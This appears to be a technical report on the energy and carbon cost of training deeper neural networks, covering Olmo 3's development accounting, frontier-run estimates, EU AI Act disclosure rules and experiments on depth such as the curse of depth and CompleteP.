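The 2025 Olmo study assumes 3,700 kg of embodied carbon for a server with eight chips, or 463 kg per chip, based on an account of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. Spread over four years, or about 35,000 hours, this is 0.013 kg per chip-hour. At that rate, the 48-layer run has 13 kg of embodied carbon, which is 3% of its total carbon in Texas and about a third in France.

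Léobet and colleagues start from a similar amount. Each of their servers holds four H100s at 164 kg each, and the rest of the machine adds 1,400 kg, or 514 kg per chip in total. They spread this over ten years, because Jean Zay's operators use equipment intensively for about six years and then move it to lighter work. That gives less than 0.007 kg per chip-hour, half the Olmo figure. But they also include data storage, power and cooling equipment, refrigerant leaks and diesel for emergency generators, which raises the total to 0.017 kg, or 46% of all emissions per chip-hour.

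The two results are close only because a longer lifetime offsets a wider boundary. Neither lifetime is well established for AI hardware. Smith and colleagues assume an average of five years, with a range of 4 to 5.5, and mention industry reports of some chips lasting only one to three. A two-year life would double the Olmo figure. Idle time would also raise it, because dividing by every hour in four years assumes the chips are always in use.

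The manufacturing estimates are also weak. The 164 kg per H100 comes from NVIDIA's own summary, which Léobet and colleagues acknowledge covers only part of the chip's production. This uncertainty affects decisions about depth mainly on clean grids. Extra layers increase embodied carbon in proportion to chip-hours, just as they increase electricity use. A shallower network uses fewer chip-hours, but the chip has already been made, so the unused hours reduce manufacturing emissions only if they eventually lead someone to buy less hardware.

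### Why very large runs emit more than ideal scaling predicts

If chips always ran at peak speed, emissions would rise in direct proportion to compute. Jiang and Chen's program, CarbonScaling, estimates how far real training departs from this. For a given network width, it sets the number of layers and experts and uses these to calculate the number of parameters. It then calculates the compute needed to train on 20 tokens per parameter.

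Next, the program searches for a way to finish the training within three months. It starts with the number of chips that would be enough at peak speed and tries different ways of dividing the model and the data among them, simulating the time spent on arithmetic, on memory and on communication between chips. If no arrangement meets the deadline, it adds chips and tries again. The result gives the number of chips, the duration and the utilisation, which the program converts to emissions:

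> chip emissions = chips × duration × PUE × carbon intensity × (static power + adjusted dynamic power × utilisation)

It adds the power of the rest of the system and an embodied share based on each component's area or memory capacity. Jiang and Chen assume a PUE of 1.1, 127 grams of CO2e per kWh and a five-year hardware life. That carbon intensity is 38% of the Austin figure, so their totals would be considerably higher there.

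They compare the results with an ideal case that has no embodied carbon and in which the fewest possible chips run constantly at peak speed and power. The modelled emissions are about two to five times the ideal. The gap is similar in the running example. At peak speed, the 48-layer network would need 407 chip-hours, which at 700 watts and a PUE of 1.2 comes to 342 kWh, just over a quarter of the 1,275 kWh estimate.

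The gap widens for the largest models because doing more compute in the same three months takes more chips, which spend more time exchanging results. While they wait, the chips do less arithmetic but still draw static power, and each hour still carries its share of embodied carbon. Because of this lower utilisation, the run needs even more chips to finish on time, which adds more communication.

In the model, newer chips reduce emissions at ordinary sizes because each one does more arithmetic, so a run needs fewer of them. Above about 100 trillion parameters, the benefit shrinks because faster chips spend more time idle. Processing larger batches of text at each step recovers some of the benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts reported parameter counts far lower, near one trillion for the past three years, though the leading laboratories have stopped publishing theirs.

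There is good evidence that emissions exceed the ideal, since every real run has idle time and hardware to account for. The size of the gap is much less certain for the largest simulated models. Jiang and Chen checked their power model on a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip, and their utilisation estimates against published results for far smaller models.

The program's rule for depth is also doubtful. The paper gives the number of layers as 0.402 × N^0.75, where N is the width, and says this fits the models trained by Hoffmann and colleagues. For Chinchilla's width of 8,192, the rule gives 346 layers, but Chinchilla has 80. The formula may be a misprint. If the program does use it, the simulated networks are far deeper than those developers train, and their long pipelines would lead the program to overestimate idle time.

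### Energy and power of frontier runs

The 48-layer run uses about as much electricity as a small household does in a few months. The largest training runs use far more. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, used 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used 310 GWh, about 240 times as much electricity as GPT-3.

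That estimate follows the same steps as the running example:

> 246 million H100-hours × 0.7 kW × 0.75 × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 310 GWh

Grok 4's data centre ran mainly on gas turbines, so training emissions are estimated at about 154,000 tonnes. Estimated water use is about 750 million litres, based on average rates for gas power and data centres. The least certain input is the number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements about how much it had scaled up training.

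Stanford HAI gives 72,816 tonnes for the same model, less than half as much. If the run did use 310 GWh, its electricity would have emitted 0.235 kg per kWh, about half the carbon intensity of gas power. Estimates for GPT-4 vary even more. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* cites 3,088 tonnes, Stanford HAI gives 5,184, and Jiang and Chen quote more than 15,000. None of these estimates is precise enough to compare two models of similar size.

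Large differences are more informative than small ones. Stanford HAI puts training emissions at 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B and 597 tonnes for DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters in total. Most of the gap arises because DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, compared with Llama's 405 billion.

Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training at around 10²⁶ FLOPs, nearly 70,000 times the 48-layer run. With the same H100 assumptions, a run of that size would use about 88 GWh and emit 29,000 tonnes on the Austin supply. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year, so newer chips would need less. All these figures cover only final training runs, not the experiments before them.

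Reports on frontier training often give power in megawatts instead of energy in megawatt-hours. Power is the rate at which a run uses electricity, so total energy also depends on how long the run lasts. Stanford HAI lists Grok 3 and Llama 4 Behemoth, a large Meta model, among the models that needed more than 100 MW to train. A 90-day run at 100 MW uses 216 GWh.

The largest data centres set a rough upper limit on the energy a training run at one site can use. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with computing equipment that can draw about 1,037 MW, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. If New Carlisle trained one model at full capacity for 90 days, with a PUE of 1.2, it would use about 2,700 GWh, nearly nine times the estimate for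 Grok 4. Actual runs may use much less, because a site can divide its chips among many jobs.

The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, while chip efficiency has improved more slowly. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest training runs will each draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Even the low end is nearly four times New Carlisle's present capacity, so Ostrovsky expects developers could link several data centres to train one model.

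## Counting experiments, failed runs and post-training

Developers test settings, designs and mixtures of training text before the final training run, and again for each stage of post-training, and some of those attempts fail. The most detailed public account of this work covers Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Morrison and colleagues logged the chips' power draw more than once a second and added up the chip-hours of every stage, including the experiments.

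### Where Olmo 3's electricity went

Both sizes of Olmo 3 started with pretraining on 6 trillion tokens. They then went through mid-training (a shorter stage on selected text), training on long documents, and finally supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Each size then split into two variants, Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. Both variants went through preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. Instruct also had its own short round of fine-tuning.

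| | Chip-hours | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | 1,947 | 647 |
| Development | 6.85 million | 8,300 | 2,757 |
| Generating training data | 4.87 million, on less powerful chips | 2,030 | 675 |
| Making the hardware | – | – | 172 |
| Total | | 12,300 | 4,251 |

The electricity figures for development and data generation come from dividing the published emissions by the carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh. The final runs used 16% of the total electricity, so a report covering only those runs would leave out about five-sixths of the total.

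The data-generation figure is the roughest because it is calculated from an assumed 200 watts per chip and the overheads and carbon intensity of the Texas data centre, although the work ran on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee.

Leaving data generation aside, development took 82.2% of the chip-hours. The share varies by stage:

| Stage | Final runs (chip-hours) | Development (chip-hours) | Development share |
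|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 36,000 | 467,000 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning: writing text | 80,000 | 830,000 | 91.3% |

Pretraining has the lowest development share because its final runs are so long, but it still used more development hours than any other stage. Pretraining and mid-training together account for three-quarters of all development hours. Preference training has a development share of 97.1% but used less than 1% of the development hours, so a stage with a high share isn't necessarily a good place to save hours.

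Morrison and colleagues attribute the large total to the number of stages, since each has its own settings and data to test. They count all of this work toward Olmo 3, though some of what the team learned will presumably help with later models.

### What the earlier figure of 50% means

In their 2025 study of earlier Olmo models, Morrison and colleagues counted 813 development runs, which used 459 MWh. Full training runs used 913 MWh. Development accounted for a third of the total electricity and 41% of the total chip-hours.

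The 2026 paper overstates this result, describing development as about half of total compute and roughly equal to the compute used for the final models. It then reports that development's share rose by about 65%, from 50% to 82%. But the 50% is relative to final training, while the 82% is relative to the total. Measured the same way in both studies, development rose from 33% to 81% of the electricity, or from 0.5 to 4.3 kWh per kWh of final training.

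Even the 50% depends on what counts as development. The 913 MWh includes 84 MWh for six models that the team trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those models as development raises the ratio to 66%.

Total emissions also need adjusting before the two studies are compared, because the earlier one left out server overhead. Applying the later study's factor of 1.74 would raise the earlier total from 493 tonnes to about 840, making Olmo 3's 4,251 tonnes five times as large instead of almost nine. Part of the remaining increase comes from data generation, which has no entry of its own in the earlier accounts.

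### Evidence from company spending

Commercial laboratories might work differently from Olmo, a research project that publishes its methods. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split at three companies from financial data. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research computing spending from stock-market filings. They estimated the FLOPs of each model released about a quarter later, converted them to chip-hours using an assumed utilisation, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For OpenAI, they used their own earlier estimate.

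| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

Olmo 3's 16%, which includes data generation as these company figures do, falls inside this range. The agreement is useful but imprecise. It is useful because Olmo 3's figure comes from chip measurements and the range comes from company accounts. It is imprecise partly because about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model and related models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's filing also leaves out the cost of hardware it owns, so the company's true share may be lower than 12.3%.

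These are shares of money, not of FLOPs. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. As Denain and Wu explain, this would make the gap between experiments and final runs smaller in FLOPs, because a poorly used chip does less arithmetic for each hour of rent. Morrison and colleagues write, incorrectly, that the gap would be even larger. A poorly used chip's electricity use falls much less than its arithmetic does. In the Olmo 3 project, development took 82.2% of chip-hours and 80.9% of chip energy. A development multiplier should therefore be applied to chip-hours or kilowatt-hours, not to the FLOPs from the 6PD formula.

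### Inference inside training

In reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, the model has to produce its own training material. It writes many attempts at a problem, which is the same work as inference. A program then checks the answers, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. In Olmo 3's setup, one group of chips wrote the attempts and another computed the updates.

Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took 98.5 MWh, 17 times the 5.7 MWh for Instruct. Generating text accounted for about 87% of Think's total, though this share is approximate because the energy for generation is chip-hours multiplied by an estimated 600 watts. Think's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips that computed updates processed 18.7 billion tokens, compared with 0.56 billion for Instruct. Those chips spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for text and drew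 only 130 to 220 watts each.

The factor of 17 applies to the larger models and excludes the fine-tuning on reasoning examples that both variants share. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the factor is 1.8. The shared fine-tuning took 24.9 MWh at the larger size, and including it for both variants reduces the factor from 17 to 4. From the start of pretraining to release, the larger Think model took 1,613 MWh and the larger Instruct model 1,520 MWh, a difference of 6%.

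Text generation matters more when the experiments are included. If the chips also drew 600 watts during trials, generating text for reinforcement learning used about 1,140 MWh across the project. Generating training data used another 2,030 MWh. These two tasks, which involve running models rather than computing gradients, together used about a quarter of all the electricity behind Olmo 3.

Removing layers can therefore save electricity in training as well as in use, but only if engineers do so before reinforcement learning begins. If they had halved the depth of the larger Think model at that point, generating text in the final run would have used about 43 MWh less, equal to 3% of the electricity used to pretrain the model. If all the reinforcement-learning trials, at both sizes, had also used half-depth models, the saving would have been about 520 MWh, or more than a third of the electricity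 used to pretrain the larger model.

Both figures are upper estimates because they leave out the retraining that pruning requires. They also assume that the shortened models would learn as quickly as the full models and write attempts of the same length.

### What extra layers add to development

Under Schwartz and colleagues' E × D × H rule, doubling the number of layers doubles the energy used by every full-depth trial. In the running example, a trial on a tenth of the text takes 64 kWh with 24 layers and about 128 kWh with 48. Twenty such trials take 1,280 kWh with 24 layers and about 2,550 kWh with 48, twice as much as the final run of the same depth.

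The published Olmo ratios give a range for the whole project:

| Basis for the multiplier | Multiplier | 24 layers (kWh) | 48 layers (kWh) | Added by 24 more layers (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 1 | 640 | 1,275 | 635 |
| Earlier Olmo models | 1.5 | 960 | 1,910 | 950 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining only | 3.2 | 2,050 | 4,080 | 2,030 |
| Olmo 3, all stages | 5.3 | 3,390 | 6,760 | 3,370 |

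The third row suits the running example best because the example has no post-training. On that basis, adding 24 layers uses about 2,000 kWh, compared with 635 kWh if only the final run is counted.

The table assumes that the energy used in development grows in proportion to that of the final run, but it may not. Developers can run many of their trials on small models, although in the 2025 study about 70% of the development footprint came from the two largest sizes, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, partly because the team gave them priority. If settings carry over between depths, a developer can tune a 12-layer network and transfer the settings to a final network of 24 or 48 layers, and the trials use the same energy in either case. However, a deeper network that proves unstable in training needs more trials, and each trial also uses more energy.

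### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to keep technical documentation that covers each model's training compute and its "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the compute. The duty took effect in August 2025, as Euronews (2024) had reported it would.

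EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the energy requirement in place. The postponed deadlines listed by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, are for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring.

This documentation isn't public. A Code of Practice that helps providers comply with the Act includes a *Model Documentation Form*. Under the form, the energy figure goes only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request and in confidence. The Act's separate list of information for companies that build products on a model doesn't include energy. A company that licenses a large model and prunes it therefore has no right under that list to learn how much energy was used to train the parent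 model.

The form has an entry for training energy in megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, and another for the compute of a standard inference task. It has no separate entry for experiments or failed runs. If a project's electricity use were divided as Olmo 3's was, a provider could enter only the final runs and omit most of the electricity. Providers may also write "N/A" if a computing or hardware supplier withholds the information they need, but they should state what is missing.

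A member of the European Parliament complained that this exemption conflicts with the Act. The Commission replied that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to address the energy question and explain its position. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* listed the inquiry as open that spring.

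Another problem is that providers can choose how to measure. In 2024 an AI Office official told Euronews that once the Office had a method, it could set it out in a delegated act, a binding supplement to the law. In 2026 the Commission was still consulting on how to measure energy across development, training and inference, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The same work could lead to an energy label for AI, but MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Act gives the Commission no legal basis for one.

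International commitments are even weaker. Signatories to COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, launched at the UN climate talks in November 2026, agree to support environmental reporting, but the pledge creates no obligations. Only nine countries signed at the launch, and Alibaba was the only large technology company to do so, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026).

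### What laboratories publish

Voluntary reports mostly cover final training runs of models that anyone can download. Meta has published emissions for its Llama models and electricity use for some of them. Google reported combined emissions of 131 tonnes for pretraining two sizes of the first Gemma models. It did not give electricity use or carbon intensity, so outsiders cannot check the figure or divide it between the two models. The 2022 account of BLOOM also included hardware manufacturing and the electricity used by idle chips.

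Developers of closed models publish less. Joshi (2026), a climate analyst who campaigns against the industry's use of fossil fuels, states in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* that Anthropic has never disclosed any energy or emissions data. Some large companies publish company-wide climate targets. Amazon, for instance, aims to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% from its 2019 level by 2030. Such targets don't show how much energy one model used or how much carbon it emitted, or how much its extra layers added to either.

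### What a checkable report contains

Morrison and colleagues recommend that developers report every stage of training, include development at least as a multiple of the final run, and disclose the efficiency and power sources of their data centres. A reader checking a claim about depth also needs the network's size and the amount of training text.

| Entry | Example from Olmo 3 | What a reader can check |
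|---|---|---|
| Depth, width, active parameters and training tokens | 32 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | FLOPs of the final run |
| Chip type and chip-hours for each stage | 1,050,287 H100-hours for pretraining | Utilisation |
| Chip power, and whether measured or assumed | 620–649 watts, measured in pretraining | Electricity used by the chips |
| Server overhead and PUE | 1.74 and 1.2 | Total electricity |
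| Carbon intensity and accounting method | 0.332 kg per kWh, from the supplier | Emissions |
| Development, in kWh or as a multiple | 4.3 times the final runs | How much a final-run figure omits |
| Text generated for training | 4.87 million chip-hours for training data | Inference carried out before release |

For a pruned model, the report should also name the parent model, give the depth before and after pruning, and state at which stage engineers removed the layers. Without the stage, a reader can't tell whether reinforcement learning ran at full or reduced depth.

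## Choosing how deep to make the network

The calculations so far give the energy that extra layers add to training and to the experiments before it. Choosing a depth also requires an estimate of how much those layers improve the results. In the speech and language experiments below, extra layers help less as networks get deeper. In some simulated robot tasks, a network starts to succeed only once it has enough layers.

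### Measured energy from 18 to 419 layers

In *Assessing the Energy and Carbon Emissions of Neural Speaker Verification Model*, Leguillier and colleagues trained ResNets of six depths for speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. They used the same recordings and the same type of chip for every network, and measured energy with sensors in the servers. They scored each network by its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The error rates below are averages over five test sets. The last column is the extra energy divided by the drop in error, both relative to the row above.

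| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Error (%) | Training energy (kWh) | Reported carbon (kg CO2e) | Extra kWh per 0.01 points of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9 | 4.11 | 63 | 0.79 | – |
| 34 | 16 | 3.90 | 46 | 0.66 | Less energy |
| 50 | 17 | 3.75 | 52 | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| 101 | 38 | 3.54 | 135 | 4.26 | 4 |
| 200 | 61 | 3.44 | 223 | 3.09 | 9 |
| 419 | 133 | 3.35 | 896 | 13.73 | 75 |

When depth increased from 200 to 419 layers, training energy quadrupled and the error fell by 0.09 percentage points. Depth alone doesn't explain the fourfold rise, because the number of layers and the number of parameters each slightly more than doubled. Running the trained 419-layer network took about 1.6 times as much energy as running the 200-layer one. Memory is a likely cause of the difference, because the 419-layer network was too large to run in full precision on the 32-gigabyte chips, and training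 needs more memory than inference. If training energy had risen only in proportion to depth, the last step would have taken about 27 kWh per 0.01-point drop in error, still three times as much as the previous step.

Almost all of the last gain comes from CN-Celeb, a Chinese test set unlike the training recordings, where the error fell from 10.81% to 10.37%. On the other four sets it changed by 0.04 points or less, and on one of them it rose. The error on CN-Celeb was still falling steadily, by 0.28, 0.43 and 0.44 points over the last three steps in depth, although Leguillier and colleagues call the difference on unfamiliar recordings negligible. A developer whose users resemble the speakers in CN-Celeb could reasonably choose a deeper network than the average suggests. However, the table gives only one result for each network, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

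Widening the network reduced error less than deepening it. Doubling the number of channels in the 50-layer network raised training energy to 121 kWh and lowered the error to 3.68%, while going to 101 layers raised it to 135 kWh and lowered the error to 3.54%. With four times the channels, training used 438 kWh and the error was 3.77%, slightly worse than the original network's. With half the channels, training used 40 kWh and the error was 3.89%, about the same as that of the 34-layer network, which has three times as many parameters.

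Rearranging the layers was the most energy-efficient way to lower the error. A ResNet groups its layers into four stages, and moving most of the 50-layer network's layers into the second stage lowered the error from 3.75% to 3.65% for less than 1 kWh of extra energy. Going from 101 to 200 layers lowered the error by the same amount but used an extra 87 kWh.

The table needs to be read with caution because the 18-layer network used more energy than the 34-layer one, although it does less arithmetic. The paper does not explain why, but a slow or interrupted run, with chips idling, could produce this result.

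The carbon figures don't follow the energy figures either. The 101-layer network has higher reported emissions than the 200-layer one, despite using 39% less electricity. Dividing carbon by energy gives 12 to 32 grams per kWh, well below the French average of about 50 stated in the paper. The monitoring software can use live grid data, so carbon intensity could vary between runs made at different times. At 50 grams per kWh, the 419-layer run would have emitted 45 kg instead of the reported 13.7 kg. Energy use is therefore a better basis than emissions for comparing depths.

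### Language models from 12 to 32 layers

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of width 2,048 at four depths, in an experiment close to the running example. They trained each model on 10 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate separately for each depth. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The paper gives no energy figures, so the estimates below use the 6PD formula and the running example's conversion to electricity.

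| Layers | Parameters (billions) | Perplexity | Effective layers | Estimated energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 | 13.72 | 12 | 47 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 13.65 | 13 | 63 |
| 24 | 1.7 | 13.53 | 15 | 90 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 13.47 | 18 | 121 |

From 12 to 32 layers, the number of parameters rose 2.56-fold and perplexity fell by less than 2%. Each 0.01 drop in perplexity took a little over 2 kWh up to 24 layers, and more than 5 kWh from 24 to 32. Scores on four multiple-choice tests improved by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points over the whole range. The networks scored between 24% and 28% on one of these tests, MMLU, which has four options per question, so even the deepest did little better than guessing.

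The experiment may understate how much depth helps in a longer run. Ten billion tokens is only about 4 per parameter for the 32-layer network, far below the usual rule of 20. Deep networks can also learn slowly at first. Dey and colleagues tested one common way of scaling depth, and their training curves show the deeper networks starting behind the shallower ones and overtaking them later.

#### How many layers did little

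To find out which layers mattered, Muhtar and colleagues replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation. They counted a layer as effective if this raised the loss by more than 10%. By that test, 14 of the 32 layers in the deepest network were not effective. It had 20 more layers than the 12-layer network, but only six more effective ones.

The paper's text and table give different figures for the share of effective layers. The text gives 0.75 at 12 layers and 0.53 at 32, while the counts in the table give 1.00 and 0.56. The figures in the text match those from another experiment in the paper, which compares 16 and 32 layers at a fixed size of 1.2 billion parameters, so they probably belong there. The share falls with depth in both the text and the table, but more steeply in the table.

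The 10% threshold matters more than this discrepancy. The loss of these networks is about 2.6, so a layer has to lower it by about 0.26 to count as effective. Going from 12 to 32 layers lowered the loss by only 0.018. A layer that fails the test could therefore still lower the loss by more than those 20 extra layers did together.

The count also depends on the threshold. In a separate check on a 32-layer network, about 9 layers counted as doing little at a threshold of 5%, and about 18 at 20%. By these figures, about 9 of the 32 layers lie between the two thresholds, although Muhtar and colleagues write that very few layers fall near the boundary. "14 of 32 layers did little" describes the trend fairly, but it doesn't mean that the network would perform equally well without those layers.

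### The curse of depth

Sun and colleagues proposed an explanation for weak late layers in 2025 and named the pattern the curse of depth. It starts from the way most current transformers combine their layers. Each layer takes a copy of the signal, rescales it to a standard size (normalisation), processes it, and adds the result back to the original:

> next x = x + F(normalised x)

The signal x therefore accumulates the output of every layer so far. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short argument that each new layer's contribution shrinks relative to this signal. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The squared lengths of independent vectors add up, so after L layers the signal has a length of about √L. The next layer's vector is about a fifth as long as the signal after 25 layers, and a tenth as long after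 100.

Late layers can learn to produce larger outputs, and in trained networks they do. But this makes the signal grow even faster, so the layers after them need still larger outputs to have the same influence.

Muhtar and colleagues found both parts of this pattern in their networks. The variance of the signal, a measure of its size, grew with depth. Later layers also came closer to passing their input through unchanged, judging by how each layer's output responded to small changes in its input. The theorem they take from Sun and colleagues assumes that variance grows exponentially, although they describe the growth in practice as slower. The simpler argument about lengths needs only steady growth.

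It is less clear that the variance causes the weakness. Muhtar and colleagues changed the starting weights of a 16-layer network, which cut the variance by about a third, but the share of effective layers stayed at 0.81 and the loss rose slightly. In another test, they strengthened weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. A moderate amount reduced the variance and made more layers effective, but a larger amount reduced the variance further and made fewer layers effective, so lower variance alone evidently isn't enough to make more layers effective. Their own recipe, which combines several ways of reducing variance, did raise accuracy by 4.6 points.

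The remedy from Sun and colleagues has had mixed results. It divides the normalised signal entering each layer by the square root of the layer's position, to slow the signal's growth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that the scaling concentrated computation in the earlier layers and did not make better use of the later ones.

*LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tests the remedy at much greater depths. Networks with the remedy got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the learning rate tuned for each depth. Standard transformers at a shared learning rate kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512, though the 512-layer result comes from a single run. So networks of 24 or 48 layers still train despite the curse of depth, but each extra layer improves them only a little.

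Protein models show a similar pattern. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 protein sequence models from seven model families, skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the later layers changed. In the largest ESM2 model, which has 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the layers in the second half barely affected the layers after them. In most families, this pattern was stronger in larger models. In ESM3, a later model that also takes protein structure as input, the layers with the least influence were mainly near the start.

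This test can understate the importance of late layers, because they have few layers after them to influence but can still change the answer directly. When Siji and colleagues extracted a prediction after every layer of the ESM2 models, its agreement with the final prediction rose most in the last few layers of the larger models.

### Deep and narrow or shallow and wide

The deeper language models above were also larger, so that experiment doesn't isolate depth. Dey and colleagues isolated it by training 7 to 10 model shapes at each of three sizes (about 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters), using 20 tokens per parameter.

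They argue that earlier comparisons put deep networks at a disadvantage. Developers usually tune settings such as the learning rate on small networks and then apply them to large ones. If the best settings change with depth, the deep network trains badly because its settings are wrong, and the comparison blames its depth. Their method, CompleteP, prevents this mainly by dividing the output of every block by the number of layers:

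> next x = x + (1/L) × F(normalised x)

In practice, the divisor is the ratio of the network's depth to that of the small network used for tuning. The method also adjusts several other settings, such as weight decay.

Each layer's contribution is divided by L because training changes the layers in related directions, so the changes add up in proportion to L. Dividing by L keeps their total effect the same at any depth. At the start of training, the layers' contributions are random and partly cancel. Their sum then grows only as √L, and dividing by √L would be enough to keep the signal stable.

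Dividing by √L can also keep training stable, but only if the learning rate falls as 1/√L. Dey and colleagues show what this loses with a block that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. When training changes both weights, the product changes by

> a × (change in b) + b × (change in a) + (change in a) × (change in b)

The last term is the only one that depends on both changes. With the smaller learning rate, it shrinks relative to the others as 1/√L, so at 100 layers its relative size is a tenth of what it would be at one layer. The block then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, which researchers call lazy learning. With CompleteP, the learning rate and the last term's relative size both stay the same as depth increases.

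The table compares two networks of about 1.5 billion parameters. The earlier method, µP, adjusts the settings for width but not for depth.

| | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with µP | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| Loss when dividing by √L | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| Loss with CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 |
| Compute saved by CompleteP over µP | 11.8% | 34.4% |

The savings are the reduction in compute CompleteP needs to reach the same loss as µP. Each run took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 350 kWh with the running example's conversion, so the savings come to about 40 kWh and 125 kWh. Both figures depend on a curve that Dey and colleagues fitted to only three points, one for each size.

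The 34.4% is larger because µP works so badly in very deep networks, and it doesn't make the 179-layer network the better choice. Even with CompleteP, that network's loss is 0.044 higher than the 32-layer network's, despite using 3% more compute. Part of that gap may come from the amount of text, since the deeper network trained on 8% fewer tokens. Dey and colleagues set the number of tokens by total parameters, and the deeper network has fewer parameters in its token table because it is narrower.

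#### The ratio of width to depth

The ratio of width to depth describes a network's shape. Dey and colleagues trace a common rule of thumb, a width-to-depth ratio of about 100, to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. In their own experiments, the best ratios for the three network sizes were 32, 43 and 62. The best ratio rose with size, so it could approach 100 in much larger networks.

Moderate departures from the best width-to-depth ratio raise the loss only slightly. For networks of 1.5 billion parameters trained with CompleteP, the loss stays within 1% of the best down to a ratio of 11.8, or about 96 layers. With µP, it stays within 1% only down to a ratio of 38.7, or about 44 layers. Dey and several colleagues work at the chip maker Cerebras, which has an interest in this result because deep, narrow designs suit its hardware.

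In the running example, the 24-layer network has a ratio of 85 and the 48-layer network has a ratio of 43. The best ratio for a slightly different size falls between these, so neither shape is clearly wrong, and the choice between the two networks is mainly about size. A developer could improve the 24-layer network's shape while keeping its 1.21 billion parameters by using about 30 layers of width 1,800.

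At 1.2 billion parameters, Muhtar and colleagues compared a 16-layer network of width 2,048 with a 32-layer network of width 1,536. The ratio of width to depth is 128 in the first and 48 in the second. The deeper network's average accuracy on two tests was 0.5 points lower, whereas Dey and colleagues' results suggest it should have been at least as good. But the difference is about the size of the sampling error that Dey and colleagues report for one of the two tests, and Muhtar and colleagues did not use CompleteP. So at this size there is only weak evidence that shape has a large effect in either direction.

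#### Tuning on a shallow network

The more useful result for saving energy may be that settings tuned at one depth can work at another. With CompleteP, the best learning rate for a 2-layer network was still the best at 128 layers, but it shifted under the other methods. In the running example, tuning with 12 layers instead of 48 would cut the energy used by the twenty trial runs from about 2,550 kWh to about 640 kWh.

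The benefit depends on how sensitive training is to those settings. When Dey and colleagues gave each network 20 tokens per parameter and adjusted the batch size and weight decay to match, the learning rate mattered much less with every method. CompleteP still gave the lowest loss.

### Sudden gains in robot control

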